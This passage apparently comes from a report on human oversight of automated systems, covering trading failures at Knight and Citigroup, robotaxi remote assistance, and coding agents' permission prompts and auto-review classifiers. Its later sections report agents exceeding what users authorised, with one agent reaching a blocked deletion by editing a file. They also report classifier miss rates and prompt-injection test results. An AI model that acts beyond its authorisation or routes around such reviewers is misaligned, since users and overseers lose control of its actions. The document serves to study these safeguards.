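To stop only the faulty part of a system, a person has to know which part that is. The technicians' guess was reasonable, since the new code was the latest change, but it was wrong. Disconnecting everything would have required no diagnosis, but it would also have stopped a router that carried about one percent or more of all trading in US-listed shares, including customers' orders. The evidence of a fault was an unexplained position on a slow screen. Someone who does not understand the fault cannot easily judge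 whether waiting will do more harm than stopping.

With a rule made in advance, staff can disconnect a malfunctioning system before they understand what is wrong. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to do this. Such guidance might require them to disconnect the system whenever a position exceeds a certain size, whatever the cause. One of Knight's trading groups already had a similar safeguard, which automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake.

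Citigroup's fault of May 2021 was easier to stop, because staff could trace all the child orders to one parent order. The exchange noticed the flood of orders at 14:27. Citigroup's own monitoring missed it because the bug that disabled the duplicate-order check also stopped that check from raising alerts. An IT team got the trading desk's approval and cancelled the parent order by 14:45, which ended all the child orders at once. By then the firm had generated 1,066,493 child orders.

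### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The tool that could have helped build this basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly and typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order for 58 million units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600, totaling $444 billion.

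The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. A data feed had failed, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without reading the whole list. The soft limit on the basket's total value had also triggered, but its warning showed no total because the feed had failed. According to the PRA, this warning was at the bottom of the list.

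Hard blocks removed some of the orders. A second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", showed the total value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered them | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader cancelled them after a warning | 0 | $0 |
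| The algorithmic trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still free to trade when the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic checks stopped about 94 percent of the basket by value, but the two confirmations stopped none of it. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it nearly £62 million in total.

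The trader had a better chance of preventing the mistake than the Patriot crew in Kuwait did. With no missile approaching, the trader had time to act, the second pop-up showed the right figure, and one click would have cancelled everything. The confirmation still provided very little protection.

Habit may be part of the reason. In a smaller incident in November 2020, another trader closed a limit warning and explained that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. The PRA found that traders could easily click through the pop-ups, and Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in 2020 that nobody monitored whether overrides were appropriate. Neither regulator reports how often traders cancelled an order at these screens, so it is unclear whether the warnings usually caught mistakes. People can also click through approval prompts in software tools out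 of habit.

ESMA recommends requiring traders to actively dismiss a soft block, for example by entering the order details again. This helps only if they have to enter a detail that can reveal the mistake. Typing 58 million into the quantity field a second time would have repeated the error, but typing the total value in dollars might have exposed it.

A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, with the limit at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the firm did not extend it to the European desk until eleven days after the accident. Another check suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

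Standing limits are also weak if the people they restrict can change them. In a separate system for quoting prices, Citigroup's traders changed a limit on trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without getting approval, which they did not know company policy required.

### Who noticed the mistake

Two teams were supposed to monitor trading in real time. One was on scheduled leave that morning and had handed its work to a desk that normally handled clients' orders. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, the system sent this desk 284 alerts about unusually large orders, all traceable to a single trader. The desk did not pass them on. It was answering clients' questions about the falling market, and searched news services and called other trading desks to find the cause of the fall.

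The other team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the client desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk system showed a large and growing bet against European shares where the trader expected the opposite. The trader needed several attempts and about three and a half minutes to cancel the basket. Unlike Knight's technicians, the trader knew what had just gone into the system and could recognise the fault on sight.

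### What the rules ask of people and machines

The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5, November 2010) requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Each broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

The chief executive's signature made no difference at Knight. The firm's certificate of March 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, and the chief executive did not notice the wording. A supporting report signed by eight senior employees contained a similar error. The reviews behind the certificate had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

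European rules are more specific about who must do what. The European Commission's *General Organisational Requirements* (2016) are part of a regulation better known as RTS 6. They have applied since January 2018, and Britain kept them after leaving the EU.

| Decision | What people must do | What machines must do |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing or substantially updating an algorithm | A person chosen by senior management authorises it | |
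| Setting limits | The firm sets limits on prices, order values, positions and the number of exchanges before release | Block or cancel orders outside the limits on price, value, volume and number of messages |
| Sending an order that a limit has blocked | Risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it, for one trade and only in exceptional circumstances | Block the order in the first place |
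| Repeating a strategy | A designated person decides whether to restart it | Shut down after a set number of repetitions |
| Live monitoring | The trader in charge and independent risk staff both watch | Raise an alert within five seconds |
| Emergency stop | Decide when to use it | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |

After repeated trades, the system shuts down automatically and a person decides whether to restart it. That decision can wait until somebody understands what happened. The emergency stop, or kill function, leaves people with the harder decision of when to stop trading. RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill function, but does not specify how large a loss or how strange a pattern should trigger it. The kill function also cannot reverse completed trades.

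ESMA's non-binding briefing is stricter about hard blocks than Citigroup was about its quoting limits. ESMA says traders should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit with its risk and compliance staff. Splitting a blocked order into smaller ones to get round the limit counts as overriding it. ESMA also says the head of a trading desk does not qualify as an independent monitor, because the monitor has to check that desk's traders. An IT department does not qualify either, because it lacks the standing to challenge them.

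### How many algorithms one person watches

Neither these rules nor the latest supervisory reviews give a number of algorithms per person. RTS 6 requires only a "sufficient number of staff" with the right skills. Trading therefore has no figure to compare with the 18 aircraft in an air traffic controller's sector, and no evidence on how performance changes as one person supervises more algorithms.

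The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms of various sizes that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate automatic checks on orders before they reached the market, but human oversight was less consistent. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to question how they traded, and some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people allowed to operate them. In some cases, a small number of staff had to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse, though the FCA does not say how many staff or alerts were involved. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a later reply to a public request, disclosed that the regulator had required formal assurances of progress from two firms.

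The 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets prompted a 2024 review of pre-trade checks across the EU, and ESMA's briefing followed that review. Most firms had built such checks into their trading, but practice varied and was not always robust. ESMA said the briefing was meant to make national supervision more consistent.

Algorithms are also hard to count. ESMA warns that one firm may treat its trading in many shares and on many exchanges as a single strategy, while another claims to have thousands. A person monitoring one strategy at the first firm might have more to watch than a person monitoring a hundred at the second. The number of alerts is probably a better guide to workload. Citigroup's client desk received 284 alerts in six seconds, far more than anyone could read in that time.

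Trading systems are also becoming harder to understand. ESMA reports that some firms use AI, including generative AI, to produce signals that conventional trading algorithms act on, often with no human intervention. It asks firms to allow for this when they set limits. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

### Limits that add up across agents

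Limits on single orders would not have stopped Knight's router, because each child order could be acceptable while the total kept growing. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent. Similarly, a supervisor who lets each of fifty AI agents spend $100 has authorised $5,000, and more if the agents can start others with their own allowances. A limit shared by all the agents avoids this, whether people or AI monitors track the total.

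Stopping an AI agent is messier than stopping trading software. Cancelling an unexecuted order leaves nothing to clean up, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old place and some in the new. The person who stops it needs to know how far it got, because undoing its latest change without knowing that could make matters worse, as it did at Knight.

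## Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies program their cars to request help from a person when the software is uncertain how to proceed. This is meant to avoid what happened at Knight Capital, where staff had to discover that the software was trading by mistake. A few dozen people can then support thousands of driverless taxis, provided that the cars request help when they should and the answers are right.

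### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo is the leading robotaxi company in the United States. Its head of operations, Ryan McNamara (2026), described its remote assistance in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the practice at seven companies. The car's software does all the driving. When a scene is ambiguous, the software sends a question to a free assistant with the right certification. It may be as simple as whether the car is clean, or it may be a request for a path around an obstacle. The assistant usually answers within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for a question from another car.

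The car can reject a remote assistant's answer. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Remote assistants do not watch cars between requests, whereas the drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment had to notice problems themselves and often failed to.

A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. The team also has a tool for moving a stopped car from the edge of a fast road onto the shoulder, at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

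| Kind of decision | Who or what makes it at Waymo |
|---|---|
| Goals | The passenger, by choosing a destination |
| Limits | Regulators and Waymo, by setting where the cars may drive |
| Plans | The car; an assistant may suggest a path |
| Assignment of agents to tasks | Software, which also assigns assistants to cars |
| Routine steps | The car |
| Exceptions | The car, with an assistant's advice if it asks |
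| Irreversible acts | The car, since emergency braking cannot wait for an answer |
| Stopping | The car, for itself; Waymo or a regulator, for the fleet |
| Acceptance of the finished result | The passenger; assistants answer some checks, such as whether the car is clean |

Assistants therefore make decisions mainly in exceptional cases, and the software selects which of those cases reach them. They can help after a crash but can't prevent one. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked by itself before it hit a student. According to the NTSB (the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents), a remote assistant then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

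### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla, which has run robotaxis in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, gives its remote staff more control. Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, told Markey that they can change a car's path or nudge it a short distance. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph.

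An incident in Austin on 1 March 2026 shows why a company might want its remote staff to be able to drive its cars. After a mass shooting, a Waymo car stopped sideways across a road in the middle of a U-turn and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, climbed in and drove it to a car park. This took less than three minutes, according to Waymo, but a remote driver might have cleared the road sooner. The ambulance looked for another route, and police reported no serious consequences.

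Remote driving is riskier than remote advice when the connection is slow. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Waymo reports typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, and says sensitivity to delay is one reason it doesn't use remote drivers. Tesla did not provide a figure for its delays.

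### Two ways to count cars per person

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant.

Calculating from mileage gives a much lower figure. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week. With 70 people on duty around the clock, assistants worked 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, so the cars drove about 340 miles per assistant-hour. Assuming a moving car averages 20 to 25 mph, there were 14 to 17 moving cars per assistant.

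The figures differ because most of the fleet is not moving at any moment. At 20 to 25 miles per hour, 3,000 cars take 160,000 to 200,000 hours to drive 4 million miles, which is 32 to 40 percent of their combined hours in a week. The rest of the time, a car may be charging, parked or waiting for a passenger. Cars encounter confusing traffic when they are moving, so the lower figure is a better guide to workload. It is still an average over busy and quiet hours, and the 70 people include the response team.

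More recent figures cover Waymo's cars and rides but not its remote assistants. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) links to a report that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, compared with just over 400,000 across all Waymo's cities in February. Waymo reportedly plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. At 43 cars per assistant, that fleet would need about 465 assistants on duty, but McNamara expects cars to need help less often per mile as the software improves.

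Remote assistants work as a pool, much like staff in a call centre. No assistant is responsible for particular cars, so neither ratio is a span of control like an air traffic controller's 18 aircraft. The workload depends on how often calls come, how long each one takes and how many arrive at once.

### A blackout that made many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo told city officials that slow responses left some cars stationary at junctions, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

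*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing one may require moving another first, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car separately.

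Waymo responded to the backlog by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was small. With the change, part of the decision depends on standing limits instead of approval in advance. Waymo does not report how often an assistant's confirmation had prevented a mistake, so it is unclear whether the change reduced safety, or by how much.

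Christopher Nalevanko, general counsel of the robotaxi company Zoox, told Markey that Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add staff or make fewer robotaxis available. Limiting the number of robotaxis keeps people involved by reducing demand for their help, but it also means fewer rides.

### The wrong answer about a school bus

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an answer from remote assistance that made a car less safe. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, signals that require drivers to stop under Texas law. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

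The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on, passing the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the assistant answered, and nobody crashed.

The car could reject the assistant's advice, but that did not help, probably because the assistant had supplied the fact the software was unsure of. A car can reject a path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. Here the road ahead may well have been clear, so the assistant's answer removed the only reason to wait, which was that the bus might be loading children. In March 2026 the NTSB was still investigating the cause, and its account does not describe what the assistant could see.

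Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence, since Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need only a local one. But this assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain the error.

Remote answers may explain only some of the school-bus violations. Waymo said it had finished a software update in November 2025 to fix the problem, but most of the incidents came later. On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

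### The rate that no company disclosed

Markey asked the seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance, and in what proportion of sessions a person's input changes the vehicle's driving plan. All seven declined to say how often people step in, according to his March 2026 report. Markey argues that the public needs this rate to judge how autonomous the vehicles are.

The companies gave several reasons for withholding the figures. Waymo called them trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said its rate changed constantly and companies have no standard way to measure it, so comparisons could mislead. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the rate varied for Aurora's driverless trucks, which are designed to pull over safely if nobody answers.

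Waymo also argued that the number of requests is a poor guide to how its software performs, because cars resolve the "vast majority" of them before an assistant answers. Some requests are extra checks that a car makes even when it could proceed confidently. This is a fair objection to counting requests, since a car that sends many may just be cautious. But Markey had also asked how often human input changed the driving plan, and Waymo withheld that figure too. An assistant's answer may be an effective decision if it changes the car's plan, but it is at most a nominal one if the car has already resolved the question.

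The staffing ratio of 43 cars per assistant cannot replace these figures, because it is consistent with very different rates of requests. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time. If the cars ask for help once every four miles, each assistant handles 84 requests an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time. If they ask once every 400 miles, each assistant is busy less than 1 percent of the time.

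Motional, another of the seven, reported that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6 percent now, a drop it credits to better software. But without the total number of interactions, the share could also have fallen because cars were asking for more help with other things.

### Regulators and the freeway ban

When Markey published his report, no federal standards governed remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. He was also preparing a bill that would set rules on where assistants work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting.

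California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and that another had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Similar intrusions in May had led to restrictions and corrective measures. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

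Waymo then paused all its freeway driving, which covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company told Newsweek that the incidents near the construction site had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

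A ban like this can be imposed even when no car has detected that it needs help. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not request help, however many assistants are free. Someone therefore has to look for failures that produced no request, and have the power to restrict the whole fleet.

### Questions from AI agents

If a service that fifty coding agents depend on goes down, their supervisor may get fifty questions about the same fault, a backlog like the one in the blackout. Software that recognises the common cause could combine them into one question.

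Waymo's pool of interchangeable assistants is harder to copy. An assistant who has never seen a particular car can often understand a street scene in seconds, but a question about whether to change a database may depend on decisions the agent made hours earlier. Someone new to the project would have to read that history first or rely on the agent's summary. The school-bus question also shows the danger of asking for only a yes or no. An agent that asks "Is this table unused?" may delete the table after one wrong answer, even if keeping it would have done no harm.

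## Permission prompts and plans in coding agents

A coding agent's permission prompt is a yes-or-no question, but a developer may have to answer hundreds of them in a day. In 2026 the makers of several widely used coding agents began having a second AI model answer most of these questions. Much of the evidence for this change comes from Anthropic. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved nearly every command the agent asked to run but rejected more than a third of its plans.

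### What a prompt asks and what a plan shows

A developer gives a coding agent a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a fault in a login page. The agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 real sessions from open-source developers, shell commands made up more than 45 percent of the agents' actions. A shell command can be as harmless as running a test or as serious as deleting a directory.

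Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer sees each proposed action and allows or refuses it before it runs.

In plan mode, the agent studies the project and then proposes changes, such as moving the login check to the server, updating three tests and removing some old code. The developer can accept the plan or send it back with changes before the agent edits anything. Permission prompts usually concern routine steps and occasionally irreversible ones, whereas a plan describes the method and often shows whether the agent has understood the goal.

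### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 3 percent of permission prompts and 39 percent of plans. Anthropic suggests that approval fatigue helps explain the low rejection rate for prompts, though it accepts that most of the commands were probably safe. It does not report how many of the approved commands users should have refused, so the 3 percent figure does not show how carefully users reviewed the prompts.

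Plans are also rarer than permission prompts. A developer may see one plan and dozens of prompts in the same task, which leaves more attention for the plan. Refusing a command can hold up work the developer wants done, whereas sending a plan back may only mean that it needs one more step. Plans depend partly on taste too, since two competent developers can disagree about how to organise a program, so a rejected plan is not necessarily a bad one.

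Permission prompts and plans also differ in how much information they give the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, finds that plans and previews of file changes give the most information, while most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had approved actions automatically and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

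An experiment with better permission prompts suggests that information matters even before people have had time to tire. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know where the data came from.

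| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Better information also took time. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours.

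Records of real use give some independent support for Anthropic's contrast. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, but pushed back on about 46 percent of its responses by correcting them, rejecting them or reporting failures. These developers chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical. A visible failure is also easier to object to than a risky command. Still, people seem to contest an agent's direction and results much more often than they stop it midway. Decisions about plans are often effective in the sense used here, because the person can understand the proposal and regularly changes it.

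### One dangerous command among routine prompts

To test directly whether people notice a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested its automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, on the same commands.

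According to Anthropic's figures, the testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89 percent).

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have caught only six more commands. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

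Developers describe a similar decline in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

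The testers in this experiment worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than a developer would at work. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, which gave it a commercial interest in the result, and it did not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) agreed that constant prompts do not make people safe. But he pointed to the 11 percent of dangerous commands that the classifier missed and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

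People have done much better in other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who decided on each action individually blocked 60 percent of the actions that overreached. Hossain's volunteers refused 45 percent of unsafe requests even with the least informative prompt.

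One likely reason is that bad requests were common in both studies, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one per session. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions instead of shell commands. Real coding is closer to Anthropic's experiment in both respects, so its low figure is a serious warning about ordinary prompts, even if 13.6 percent is not a good estimate for developers protecting their own work.

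### How automatic review divides decisions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some actions skip the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because developers can review those edits and restore earlier versions. Narrow permissions the user has already granted still apply.

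The classifier reviews the rest, including most shell commands, requests to websites, changes outside the project and attempts to launch more agents. By default it has more than 20 rules about what to block, covering actions that destroy data, send it elsewhere, weaken security or interfere with other people's work. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because that job may belong to someone else.

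When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the person goes back to approving actions manually. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. To do one of these, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision to approve an action. It also does not receive the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This helps against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the agent in such material. But those contents may include the one fact that shows an action is wrong, such as who owns a job.

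This is management by exception within standing limits, most of which Anthropic wrote. The user still sets the goal, may ask for a plan, accepts the result and handles the few actions that are referred back to them.

### Three companies' reviewers

OpenAI took a similar approach in its coding agent Codex, which runs most commands in a sandbox that limits which files they can change and whether they can reach the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 of which needed permission to leave the sandbox. A separate reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted the user. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*,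 calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the version built by Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. Cursor's classifier is more lenient when little is at stake. It can also open project files before deciding, which helps when you can't tell from a command like "python script.py" what it will do.

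| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, edits inside the project, narrow user permissions | Actions inside the sandbox | Actions on an approved list or in a sandbox |
| How often the reviewer blocks | 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's internal use | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| When the user has to step in | After repeated blocks, or when the agent asks | When the agent finds no safer alternative | In about 7% of chats, at least once |

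These rates are not a ranking, because each company measured different actions by its own users and because a low blocking rate could mean either that the agent behaves well or that the reviewer is lax.

Anthropic also paid a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code and Codex under prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against Codex with its reviewer on. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so most of the gap between the companies came from the models. Codex's rate with full access was 19 percent, which suggests that the sandbox and the reviewer together lowered it substantially. OpenAI has since changed its reviewer.

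### From option to default in seven months

When Anthropic described auto mode on 25 March 2026, it was an option for people who wanted fewer interruptions. Its classifier had missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had authorised. A request to "clean up" some code, for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considered the classifier better than no checks, but possibly worse than careful review of every action.

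OpenAI released its reviewer in April. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would, a week later, become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. Business customers could still choose whether to use it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan for sessions in a terminal or VS Code. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week. Cursor has also made its reviewer the default for new users.

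Anthropic argued in part that many users had already stopped reviewing commands. By June, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The new default added oversight for these users, and auto mode ignores the broadest of their standing permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program.

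Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. A model graded both the harm and how clearly the user had asked for the action.

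This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, making that mode look worse than it is. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode overall, at 7.2 sessions per 100,000 against 6.3 in manual mode.

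### When nobody has stated the limit

Independent tests show a much higher miss rate when a command looks ordinary but exceeds what the user meant to allow. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that exceeded what the user meant to allow. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting something, it often got the same result by editing a file. The classifier also missed 70 percent of the unauthorized actions it did review.

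In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, on the same tasks. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allows it to delete only the user's own. The three agents' reviewers approved 54, 93 and 80 percent of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized, and stronger models did not reliably help.

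Nearly all these actions, 132 of 143, broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the rule, such as which owner's files the agent could delete. Reviewers had missed 67 to 92 percent of the 132 actions before this change and missed 8 to 26 percent after it. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an action that went too far.

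These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89 percent figure, because a classifier can recognise a clearly dangerous command but cannot apply a limit it was never given. One sentence from the user at the start helped more than a stronger reviewer. However, the researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so every rule was complete and correct. Real users may forget a limit or not realise that they need one.

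Users may also put off decisions. One group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the assistant proposed an action. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond its task, they approved two-thirds of them. Overall, this group blocked only 40 percent of such actions, compared with 60 percent among people who set no rules and reviewed each action individually. Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

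### Keeping manual approval for production systems

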